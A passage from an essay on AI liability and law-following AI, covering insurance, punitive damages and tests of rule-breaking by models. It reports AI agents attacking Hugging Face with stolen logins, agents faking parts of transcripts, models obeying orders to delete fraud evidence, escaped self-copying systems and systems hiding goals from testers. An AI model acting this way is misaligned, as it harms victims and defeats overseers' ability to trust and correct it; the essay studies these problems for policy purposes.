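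The actor could be the model, a single copy or the group of 700. If it is the model, the organiser and the agent that refused may be the same actor. Treating each copy as the actor leaves nobody to penalise, because the culprits disappeared when their runs ended. The group had leaders, a division of labour and rules about who could stop a project, much like a firm, but it lasted only a few days. OpenAI treated the model as the unit when it deactivated and encrypted the internal model and closed it to its own researchers. That is sensible as a safety measure, since every copy shares the disposition that led to the attack, but a court considering a penalty would have no theory for choosing among the three.

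*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) distinguishes two tasks. The first is to tie every action of an AI system to a person or company that can answer for it. The second is to sort the systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give those units a reason to behave. The paper proposes the A-corp, which is supposed to do both through its human owners and its shared resources.

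The Hugging Face case supports the diagnosis behind A-corps more than it supports A-corps as the remedy. The agents owned nothing, yet they cooperated very closely, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. If agents from 300 A-corps cooperated like that, a court could learn little from the boundaries between the companies about who had planned what, though it could still use the link to a human owner.

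That link is also the part that governments could copy most easily. Every agent that signs contracts, moves money or opens accounts would have to carry an identifier, and a register would show which person or company was responsible for it. After the financial crash of 2008, regulators introduced a 20-character code for every company that trades derivatives. In the EU, an investment firm may not trade for a company that lacks a required code, so firms that want the business make their clients get one. Banks and cloud providers could refuse unregistered agents in the same way.

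One identifier per company is enough to find someone to sue. To trace a fault, investigators would also need to know which version of the model was running, under whose instructions, and what that copy had done. Those records have to be kept where the agent can't get at them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. The fakes were small and easy to spot, but the agents had put a lot of effort into learning how to make them.

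An identifier also does not help with an agent that does not show it. OpenAI's agents used strangers' login details, and a superintelligent system could presumably steal or forge a registration. Doing without computers would be harder, and computers have owners. Requiring data centres to know whose agents they host might therefore catch more agents than placing a duty on the agents' owners, at least while few data centres can run such systems.

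Sometimes nobody will be able to tell which copy of a model did the damage. In 1980, California's Supreme Court heard the case of a woman who fell ill because her mother had taken a drug during pregnancy, and who could not find out which of many manufacturers had made the pills. The court let her sue several of them, each for its share of the market. A court could similarly divide the damage from a swarm of AI agents among the customers who were running the model. But the drug companies had all sold the same harmful pill, while a customer whose agent had refused to take part in an attack would pay as much as one whose agent had led it. It would be fairer to hold the developer of the shared model liable.

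### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 that learning machines would open a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over them to deserve the blame. The cases so far support his critics. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. At Hugging Face, too, a single company had built the models, switched off their safeguards, run the test and received the warnings, so the defendant is obvious and the dispute is about proof.

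The critics can add that the law has always left some losses with the people who suffer them. If a careful driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a cyclist, the cyclist usually cannot recover damages from him in tort, and people don't generally regard this as a crisis of responsibility.

In one case, however, replacing people with AI removes liability that exists now. Suppose the bakery chain's human buyers commit wrongs that cost outsiders $100,000 a year, which the chain must pay whether or not it was careless. It then replaces them with AI agents that cause only $50,000 of such harm. The harm halves, but the victims now have to prove carelessness. If they can't, they get nothing, and the chain saves $100,000 a year in damages. It would save the same amount if the agents caused $200,000 of harm, so the law gives it a reason to automate even where automation increases harm. A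 chain that knew its agents were causing this harm and did nothing would eventually look careless, but victims who each lost a few thousand dollars are unlikely to gather the evidence.

I find this the most convincing version of the gap. A legislature could close it by making whoever runs an AI agent liable for its actions as an employer is for its employees', without AI personhood or a new theory of blame. The main objection is that a small bakery cannot inspect or improve the model it rents. The legislature could let the victim sue either the operator or the developer and leave those two to share the cost. The developer would probably try to shift the cost to customers through its standard terms, so the law would have to restrict such terms, at least for small firms. Some useful systems would become more expensive and a few suppliers might withdraw them, as also happens when firms must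 pay for their employees' mistakes.

A rule that makes the operator liable does not work when a system has no operator, as with one of Bayern's companies without members, or an agent that has copied itself onto rented machines and no longer takes instructions. Regulators could borrow from the law on wild animals, under which the keeper of a tiger remains liable for what it does after it escapes. The developer or last operator would then pay for harm done by an escaped system. This seems harsher if a thief took the model, or if the developer published it and a stranger retrained it for fraud, though a developer can foresee both. It is also unclear how long the duty should last. An escaped tiger is soon caught or dies, but an escaped system could go on doing harm for years, until the damages exceeded the value of the company that built it.

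## Harms larger than anyone can pay for

A developer held liable for an escaped system could pay no more than it owns. A company that owns $2 billion and causes $400 billion of damage will lose only $2 billion, and its managers can work that out before they decide how careful to be.

### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court awards for the harm it caused. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows why this affects safety as well as compensation. A person with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident treats it like a $30,000 accident, because he loses everything in either case. He therefore takes too little care. He may also take up an activity that he would avoid if he had to bear its full cost. For example, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of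 damage.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer worth $2 billion has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $400 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. The firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $50 million a year would halve the risk. It would reduce expected harm by $1 billion a year but the firm's expected liability by only $5 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not take it.

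These figures assume strict liability. Shavell found that negligence gives a poor defendant a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Here the precaution would save the firm the whole $10 million, still far less than the $50 million it costs. Under negligence, the firm would have to be worth $10 billion for the precaution to be worthwhile, and under strict liability $20 billion. So the case for strict liability is strongest for harms that a business can pay for. For larger harms, negligence works somewhat better, provided a court can tell which precaution the firm should have taken.

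Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars, so either might take this precaution. But much of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster would destroy just as the claims arrived.

### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require the firm to buy insurance. Suppose it must have $18 billion of cover on top of its own $2 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Without the precaution, the premium is 0.5% of $18 billion, or $90 million a year. The precaution cuts the premium to $45 million and the firm's own expected losses by $5 million. Together, these savings just cover the cost of the precaution.

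The victims of a disaster would still recover only a twentieth of their losses. But the cover needed to give the firm a reason to take the precaution depends on the cost of the precaution, not on the size of the harm. If halving the risk cost $200 million a year, which would still be well worth it for society, the firm would need $78 billion of cover.

The firm would not buy such a policy voluntarily. If Shavell's man with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear.

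Compulsory insurance also works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and the precaution again saves the firm just $5 million. Insurance can even make a firm less careful. Shavell describes an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy, and may then skip safety inspections it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also distinguishes between insurers that can observe care and those that can't.

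As an alternative, he considered requiring firms to own a minimum amount before they take up a dangerous activity. That keeps their own money at stake, but it excludes firms that could easily pay for the harm they are likely to cause and lack the money only for the worst case. A rule that every AI developer must own $20 billion would leave the business to a few giant companies.

Insurers can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but to price the $400 billion risk they would have to judge whether a new training method or a second containment team halves the chance of an event that has never happened.

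### What insurers now exclude

Many insurers are preparing to cover less AI risk. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from a company's product cover. Two others apply to general liability policies. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), the broader one removes injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, while the narrower one removes only that last category.

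All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that can create content or responses. This definition sets no upper limit on ability, so it would cover a superintelligent system as well as a chatbot.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for the policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. According to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion also applies to a company's AI policies and procedures. If shareholders sued a director for failing to supervise an AI system, her insurer could therefore refuse to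 pay.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, and an exclusion filed in 20 states probably appears as 20 records. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

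Insurers that have permission to exclude AI risks may not do so. AIG got permission but said it had no current plans to use it. Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge more for AI risks than to exclude them. A few specialist insurers already do, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

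Developers cannot buy much more. CSIS cites a report from October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. The compulsory policy in the example would have to be 60 times as large. If no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. A legislature might want a ban, but it should then choose one openly. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries, called captives. A captive that keeps the risk adds nothing to what victims can recover, because its money comes from the parent company.

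### Many small companies and one shared model

Insurers are particularly worried about facing many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could not afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, included this possibility in a model of what would happen if AI systems became legal persons with limited liability (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

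His first result is that minimum capital rules stop working when companies cost almost nothing to create. Suppose an owner runs 100 AI buying agents in one company with $10 million. If an agent causes $5 million of harm, the victim recovers all of it. If the owner instead puts each agent in its own company with $100,000, the total capital is the same, but the victim recovers only $100,000 and cannot reach the other $9.9 million. Requiring a few agents in each company hardly helps, since with five the victim still recovers only $500,000. The minimum in Delaware's draft has the same weakness because it applies to each AIC separately, although the committee could refuse an owner who applied 100 times.

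The second result is that pooling risks, which is how insurance works, helps less when failures are linked. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If their failures are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and $20 million will cover them in more than 99 years out of 100. If all the companies run the same model and one defect makes them fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money to cover the worst case.

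Because the defect is in the model, only the developer can prevent it, yet under present rules the developer bears a small part of the harm. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a bank makes loans, bundles them and sells them to investors, who bear the losses if borrowers default. The developer is like the bank and the victims are like the investors, except that the victims never chose the investment and can't price it.

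Regulators make the seller of a securitisation keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca finds that a careful developer would need to bear nearly all the harm that the companies using its model could not pay for. If a shared defect in the model caused $1 billion of harm and those companies could pay $100 million, a 5% share of the rest would cost the developer $45 million, whereas under Zucca's result it would owe close to $900 million. If nobody could observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear the full $1 billion.

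Zucca also criticises capital rules that aim only to keep a firm solvent. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, a 99.5% standard. That standard would not require the developer in the example to hold any capital against the $400 billion disaster, because a 0.5% risk falls just outside its scope. Halving the risk would not reduce the firm's required capital, so the rule would give it no reason to take the precaution.

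He proposes adding together the liability of all companies under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judging capital rules by the incentives they create. Combining liability would undo the split into 100 companies, but it would work less well against an AI manager that could set up companies through strangers faster than a court could trace who controlled them. Developer liability puts the cost on the right firm, but a developer's capital is also limited, and the model includes no source for $400 billion.

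### The nuclear precedent

American reactor owners had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a nuclear accident in full. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and in 2024 extended it through 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how it works. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most the market offers. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. Together the two layers provide about $16.3 billion.

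Beyond that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to help. After a severe release, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The money may arrive slowly, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, and at that rate paying the full amount would take nearly seven years.

No accident has yet reached the second layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts insurers' claims and legal expenses from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at about $71 million. Insurers charge an average of $1.1 million a year to cover a site with one reactor. The 2011 Fukushima accident has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a similar American accident, involving three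 reactors, at $47.8 billion.

Price-Anderson is better at compensating victims than at making owners careful. The owner at fault pays the same share of the second layer as owners whose reactors had no accident. Critics also call the liability limit a subsidy, because nuclear companies don't pay the full cost of their worst accidents. Most of the pressure for safety has to come from elsewhere, mainly the commission that licenses and inspects the reactors.

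Sharing the cost of a disaster gives each company a reason to worry about the others. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage so that they monitor each other, since they understand the technology better than any insurer does. But if eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay only an eighth of the damage it caused, and rivals may not let each other look closely enough for the monitoring to work.

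The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance like that required for nuclear plants, and CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large and interconnected for private insurers. CSIS notes that Price-Anderson, the US nuclear liability scheme, covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas thousands of businesses use AI. The comparison fits better if an AI scheme covers only the few companies that train the most capable models. Even so, the full $16.3 billion available under Price-Anderson would cover only about 4% of a $400 billion disaster.

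### Punitive damages for a warning

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that nobody could compensate for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he therefore proposes that courts charge for such disasters before they happen, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Their injuries are ordinary, but the case shows that the system's goals are not what its makers thought.

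Suppose that without the precaution, the firm also has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and that the precaution would halve this risk too. Ordinary compensation adds only 5% of $10 million, or $0.5 million, to the $5 million that the firm would already save by taking the precaution. To raise the total to $50 million, the small accident would have to cost the firm $900 million, because 5% of that is $45 million. Compensation to the victims covers $10 million, so the court would have to add $890 million in punitive damages, which a firm worth $2 billion could pay.

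Weil's own formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is more ambitious, because it aims to make the firm expect to pay for all the harm it expects to cause:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*S* is the plaintiff's punitive award, and *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is all compensable harm expected from the firm's conduct. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. *EA* is the average *EP* over all compensable harms.

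In the example, *N* is about $2 billion a year. The plaintiffs lost $10 million, ten times the $1 million a year of compensable harm that the firm could expect to cause. There is only one kind of accident, so the last fraction is 1 and the award is about $20 billion. The firm cannot pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns in the warning case. Since the firm can lose no more than $2 billion, punitive damages could lead it to spend at most about $105 million a year on halving both risks, though society would gain from spending up to $1 billion.

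Insurance could raise that ceiling, and Weil's wider plan includes it. Harvard College (2026), announcing his February talk, listed strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. But some states do not let companies insure against punitive damages, and ISO has also drafted an exclusion for them.

### Objections to the proposal

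Weil accepts that his plan needs new law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says that current law greatly limits punitive damages. American courts generally award them only for malice or conscious disregard of others' safety.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award in the example is 89 times the compensation. If it were limited to nine times, the precaution would save the firm $10 million a year in total, a fifth of what it costs. Weil's best precedent is a 1993 ruling that upheld $10 million on top of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to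 punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly everyone the AI disaster threatens is outside the case. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by charging developers a fee or a civil penalty for the risk, which would also avoid giving a few plaintiffs a windfall of $890 million.

Jurors would also have to decide, without using hindsight, how likely the catastrophe had been when the firm released its system. Weil suggests that expert groups such as METR could test whether a model is capable of causing a particular disaster and how likely it is to try. Adding up the probabilities of the disasters they thought of would give a minimum estimate of the total risk. If the defence's expert put the yearly risk at 0.05% and the plaintiff's at 0.5%, the possible awards would differ tenfold, and no evidence could show which estimate was right.

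Firms might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. The clinical-trial company, for example, could have people check every consent form and leave the system's goals unchanged. Weil concedes this in a discussion of the same article, and it is why the formula includes how closely an injury is related to the catastrophic risk, which jurors would also have to estimate.

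The proposal also depends on a warning case happening first. Weil says of the clinical trial that people were lucky the system revealed itself in a harmless enough way, perhaps because it had short-term goals or understood little of its situation. A superintelligent system with long-term goals would have good reason not to reveal itself, so the proposal would probably work worst for the systems for which it is most needed. It is more promising for today's agents. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage and exposed a much larger danger, which is the kind of case Weil has in mind.

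### When nobody is left to pay

Levine (2025) pointed out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, there would be nobody left to sue. An insurer would charge nothing for that risk, because it would never have to pay a claim. Compulsory insurance therefore puts no price on extinction, however large the policy, and neither do capital rules designed to pay victims afterwards. Weil's warning cases could put a price on it, because the money would be paid before the disaster. The same problem would arise if people survived a disaster but courts could no longer enforce a judgment, or money no longer bought anything worth having.

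The threat of paying also fails if the defendant has something more important to gain or lose. The people who run a developer would die in an extinction too, so a fine would add little deterrence. If they continue, they probably think the risk is smaller than others do, or that a rival would take it anyway. Suppose the precaution delays the firm and lowers its chance of being first to build a system worth $1 trillion to the winner by one percentage point. The delay then costs the firm an expected $10 billion, far more than the $50 million it might save in premiums or damages. The precaution is still worth taking for society, which does not lose the $10 billion because a rival would gain it instead.

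Two of Shavell's remedies, safety regulation and prison, don't depend on what the firm can pay. The threat of prison deters managers who expect the courts to survive. Regulation can stop a firm before any accident, but it doesn't make the firm pay for the risk that remains, and officials must know which precautions to require. With a superintelligent system, they might know no more than the insurers do.

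## AI that obeys the law, and AI that shapes it

Fines, damages and prison act on the people behind an AI system, who must then control it. Developers could instead build systems that obey the law themselves. Whether that would work depends partly on why anyone obeys the law, an old question in legal philosophy.

### The bad man and the internal point of view

In 1832 the English jurist John Austin described law as the commands of a sovereign who can punish disobedience. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes took a similar view in 1897, when he advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares only about what will happen to him. If parking illegally saves him $30 and carries a 20% chance of a $100 fine, he does it, because the expected fine is $20.

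Officials could treat an AI system as a "bad man", someone who obeys the law only to avoid penalties. Kolt lists penalties they might use, such as confiscating the system's assets, banning it from certain work, altering it or destroying it, and gives three reasons these might fail. Developers may not want to build penalties into a product that earns them money, people may be unable to switch the system off, and the threat may not deter it. A legislature could solve the first problem by requiring developers to build in the means of punishment, but no statute would solve the other two.

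The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people in a working legal system often take what he called the internal point of view, using the law as a standard for judging their own conduct and other people's. A driver who takes this view waits at a red light at three in the morning even when there is no risk of a fine. An AI with the same attitude would obey without any threat, and Kolt suggests that it might respect the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. But he doubts that researchers could reliably tell such an AI from one that has only learned to behave well in tests.

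### Designing systems that refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. It calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever it expects the user to get away with it. The henchman resembles Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of its penalties, except that it acts for someone else. The paper sets aside whether a machine can truly accept a duty, because it would be enough for the machine to act like a person who does.

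Their main concern is government use of AI. Suppose a prison warden forges a note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses his sight. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a person and the state may be immune. A would-be dictator also needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and some of them may refuse to help, but AI systems acting as henchmen would not.

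O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. They say this would not make the agents legal persons, although a court might find that it conflicts with Utah's ban, which defines personhood by both rights and obligations. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe how developers could avoid this problem by training a system to follow the rules that would apply to a human in its position, whether or not those rules legally apply to the system.

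Legal alignment, their name for the wider field, also borrows from law in two other ways. Developers could teach systems to interpret vague instructions as judges interpret statutes. A system told to "respect privacy" would consider similar past cases and the instruction's purpose. Developers could also model a system's duties on those in legal relationships. A shopping assistant built on the law of agency would stay within the authority its user gave it, avoid conflicts of interest and ask the user about unclear instructions.

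### Which laws, and how strictly

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and do not insist that a system obey every law. It matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. Perfect obedience could even do harm, since most people would want a self-driving car to break the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital.

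The system must also determine which jurisdiction's law applies. Suppose the bakery chain's agent comes from a Californian developer, runs on a computer in Ireland and orders flour from Germany for shops in Ohio. Courts have rules for choosing between legal systems, but lawyers often argue about how to apply them, and the agent would have to apply them many times a day.

When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own reading, but it might reach a conclusion that no lawyer shares and act on it at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction must leave out anything the agent could do to influence the court, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. This method doesn't help with the many rules on government that are unlikely ever to come before a court.

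It also does not settle how much legal risk an agent may take. A company whose lawyer sees a 10% chance that a contract term is illegal will often go ahead. If 10,000 copies of an agent accept the same 10% risk on the same term, either none of the contracts is illegal or all 10,000 are. One judge's ruling could also change the behaviour of every law-following agent overnight, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges decide such cases first.

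Unjust laws are the hardest case. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must not help carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. A system that picked which laws to follow would weaken the rule of law, so one answer they consider is to train systems on international human rights as well.

Part of the difficulty disappears if an AI system may always refuse to act but may never break the law to resist. Refusing to write a cruel but lawful order is rarely illegal. This rule works less well once a government depends on a single model, because all its copies could refuse at once and stop pensions or close the courts. No individual official could do that by resigning.

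### Who would check

Penalties after the event are a weak check on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits, and on companies too poor to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want officials to test AI agents before a government uses them in high-stakes work, and to allow only those that pass. They are less certain about private companies, but suggest at least requiring developers to disclose which laws their agents are supposed to follow and how reliably they do so.

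They also describe ways to make henchmen less useful. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a henchman had talked them into. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a certificate of lawfulness, and chipmakers could design chips that would not run uncertified agents. Kolt and colleagues add independent certification in high-risk fields and reports of incidents in which systems broke the law.

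OpenAI's published specification already tells its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's January 2026 "constitution", a document that guides the training of its model Claude, did not include obeying the law among its absolute limits, according to Kolt. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that nothing in principle would stop anyone from requiring all such documents to begin with a section that overrides the rest.

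Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that testing may reward systems for imitating lawful behaviour. A superintelligent system might avoid open violations while committing others that its examiners could not detect.

### What tests of current models have found

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant, asking each to choose a supplier of printer toner 25 times in each set-up. A state environmental rule covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

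When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten models always chose a certified supplier, and the other two did so 96% and 83% of the time. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule would save the same amount, and the fine would probably never be charged, so someone who cared only about the money would break it. Five models still obeyed every time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, and its Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%. Similarly, after Israeli daycare centres introduced a fine for collecting children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

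Time pressure had the largest effect. No model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time when the prompt mentioned the rule only as background, with the same small fine, and the employee cited a deadline. Adding an instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request" brought only one model back to 100%.

Compliance across all the basic set-ups ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. These figures make lawbreaking look more common than it was, because in a third of the set-ups the prompt described the rule as not mandatory. In 96% of the violations the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so a reviewer could have caught the violation. Reviewers may lose this check, since newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

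*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave 11 models and 176 people small commercial jobs that required choosing a picture. Half of the 200 pictures were free to use and half were under copyright, and only each file's data showed which. The table gives the share of web-page attempts that used a copyrighted picture.

| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told not to worry about licences |
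|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 0% | 47% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 24% | 65% |

Without a reminder, Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance, which would give 50%. In a sample of 100 violations, about 45 happened because the model never looked at the copyright notice, and some others because it assumed the user had already paid for the files, as a new employee might. People did better than every model when told to respect copyright, but each cell of the table probably covers only about 15 people. When told not to worry about licences, the commercial models became more careful, perhaps because the word "licences" itself prompted caution. The models that anyone can download and run, such as Llama, became less careful, as people did.

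Some models also obeyed openly criminal orders. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to cover up fraud and violence. In ten runs per model, two Claude models always refused, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 Thinking refused half the time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and GLM 4.7 always obeyed.

All these models are older than the strongest ones on sale in December 2026, which may do better. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were newer than most of these models. The tests also use short tasks. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which checks whether agents break European Union law when handling ordinary requests, does not cover work with several steps, where an agent has more chances to go wrong.

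### "Maximum profit legally"

In 2021 the security researcher Bruce Schneier imagined giving an AI system all the world's laws and financial information, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expected it to find new ways of exploiting the rules, some so complicated that nobody would ever notice them.

Suppose a state requires any company with 50 or more workers to provide paid sick leave. Given Schneier's instruction, the bakery chain's system splits the 300 shops into 300 companies of ten workers each, which leaves nobody with sick leave. Forming a company, transferring a lease and rehiring a baker are all lawful, so a system that checked each step against the statute would have found no violation.

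Human lawyers thought of this trick long ago. Lawmakers could recognise it, so many statutes now count related companies together. But a superintelligent system might combine rules from tax, property and insurance law in a way that no official recognised as a scheme.

Hart's internal point of view suggests that the system should serve the law's purpose, but that purpose can be disputed. The legislature set the limit at 50 to spare small firms, and it may have been content for 300 independent franchise owners to benefit. A system that refused every arrangement it thought contrary to a law's purpose would itself be making law, and would deny its users choices the legislature had left open.

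British tax law has a narrower test. Since 2013 its general anti-abuse rule has covered only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Developers could train systems to refuse schemes the rule covers and to report other novel ones to the authorities before using them. Britain already makes the promoters of some tax avoidance schemes report them. Because an honest system would have to disclose its best ideas, companies would be tempted to use one that kept them secret.

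Kolt and colleagues suggest using the same ability for the public's benefit, by having AI systems search laws for loopholes so that legislators can close them. This would help most with bills that have not yet passed, because once a law is in force, a company's system could exploit a loophole the day it found one, while the legislature might not sit again for months.

### AI as a user of law

Kolt expects AI agents to use, write and enforce the law, as well as be subject to it in practice. In his example of the start-up, an agent might buy market data under a contract and go to court if the seller failed to deliver. It cannot sue in its own name, but it can find people to act for it, and several websites already let AI agents hire humans.

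Cheap legal work would help people who cannot afford a lawyer. A tenant whose landlord keeps her $900 deposit would not pay a lawyer $1,500 to recover it, but she would sue if an AI agent could prepare the claim for $10. But the landlord could use an agent just as cheaply to contest every claim and bring ten of his own. Unless courts also sped up, both sides would wait longer, and the delay would favour the landlord, who holds the deposit.

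### AI as a writer of law

In 2023 the city of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI in drafting its national laws, and in January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation was planning to write regulations with it. Some American judges have used AI openly, for example to explore what ordinary words mean. Others admitted using it only after critics found false material in their rulings.

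Kolt worries that nearly all this work would rest on a few underlying models. If the same model drafts a statute, advises the company that must obey it and helps the judge interpret it, a mistaken reading could go unquestioned at all three stages. Human lawyers make mistakes too, but they come from different schools and offices, and they are paid to challenge each other's readings.

He also worries that AI could make rules that change too fast or are too hard to follow. The philosopher Lon Fuller argued that to count as law, rules must be public, understandable, reasonably stable and possible to obey. An AI system could revise a regulation every hour, justify it with reasoning that no person can follow, or demand precautions that only another AI system could take. A small bakery would then need an AI system to find out whether it was breaking the law.

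The same abilities could make law clearer. A system could find contradictions between statutes, rewrite statutes in plain language, or tell the bakery which ten rules out of 10,000 apply to it. Kolt accepts that AI might make laws more consistent, which would strengthen the rule of law. Many small businesses already can't keep up with the rules that bind them, so the fair comparison for law shaped by AI is today's legal system, which falls well short of Fuller's standards.

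A legislature could have many of these benefits without giving up its authority. It could let AI propose changes at any time but bring them into force on only two fixed dates a year, and require each text to be short enough for its members to read. There would be constant pressure to relax these limits, because a slower, simpler law would leave more loopholes open. Legislators who approved every draft would be in much the same position as the board that approved 200 recommendations in a row.

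### AI as an enforcer of law

Police and tax officials catch only a small share of offences, and legislators set penalties with that in mind. If a camera catches one speeding driver in 100 and the fine is $200, a speeding driver can expect to pay an average of $2 a trip. If an AI system caught everyone, a person who drove slightly too fast to work 250 days a year would owe $50,000. The legislature could keep the same average deterrent by cutting the fine to $2, but it would have to revise thousands of other penalties.

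Perfect enforcement could be fairer in one respect. Whether a driver gets a ticket now depends partly on luck and on whom an officer chooses to stop, and a system that fined every offender alike would remove that discretion. Perfect enforcement would also reach wealthy tax evaders whose accounts take a human inspector years to untangle.

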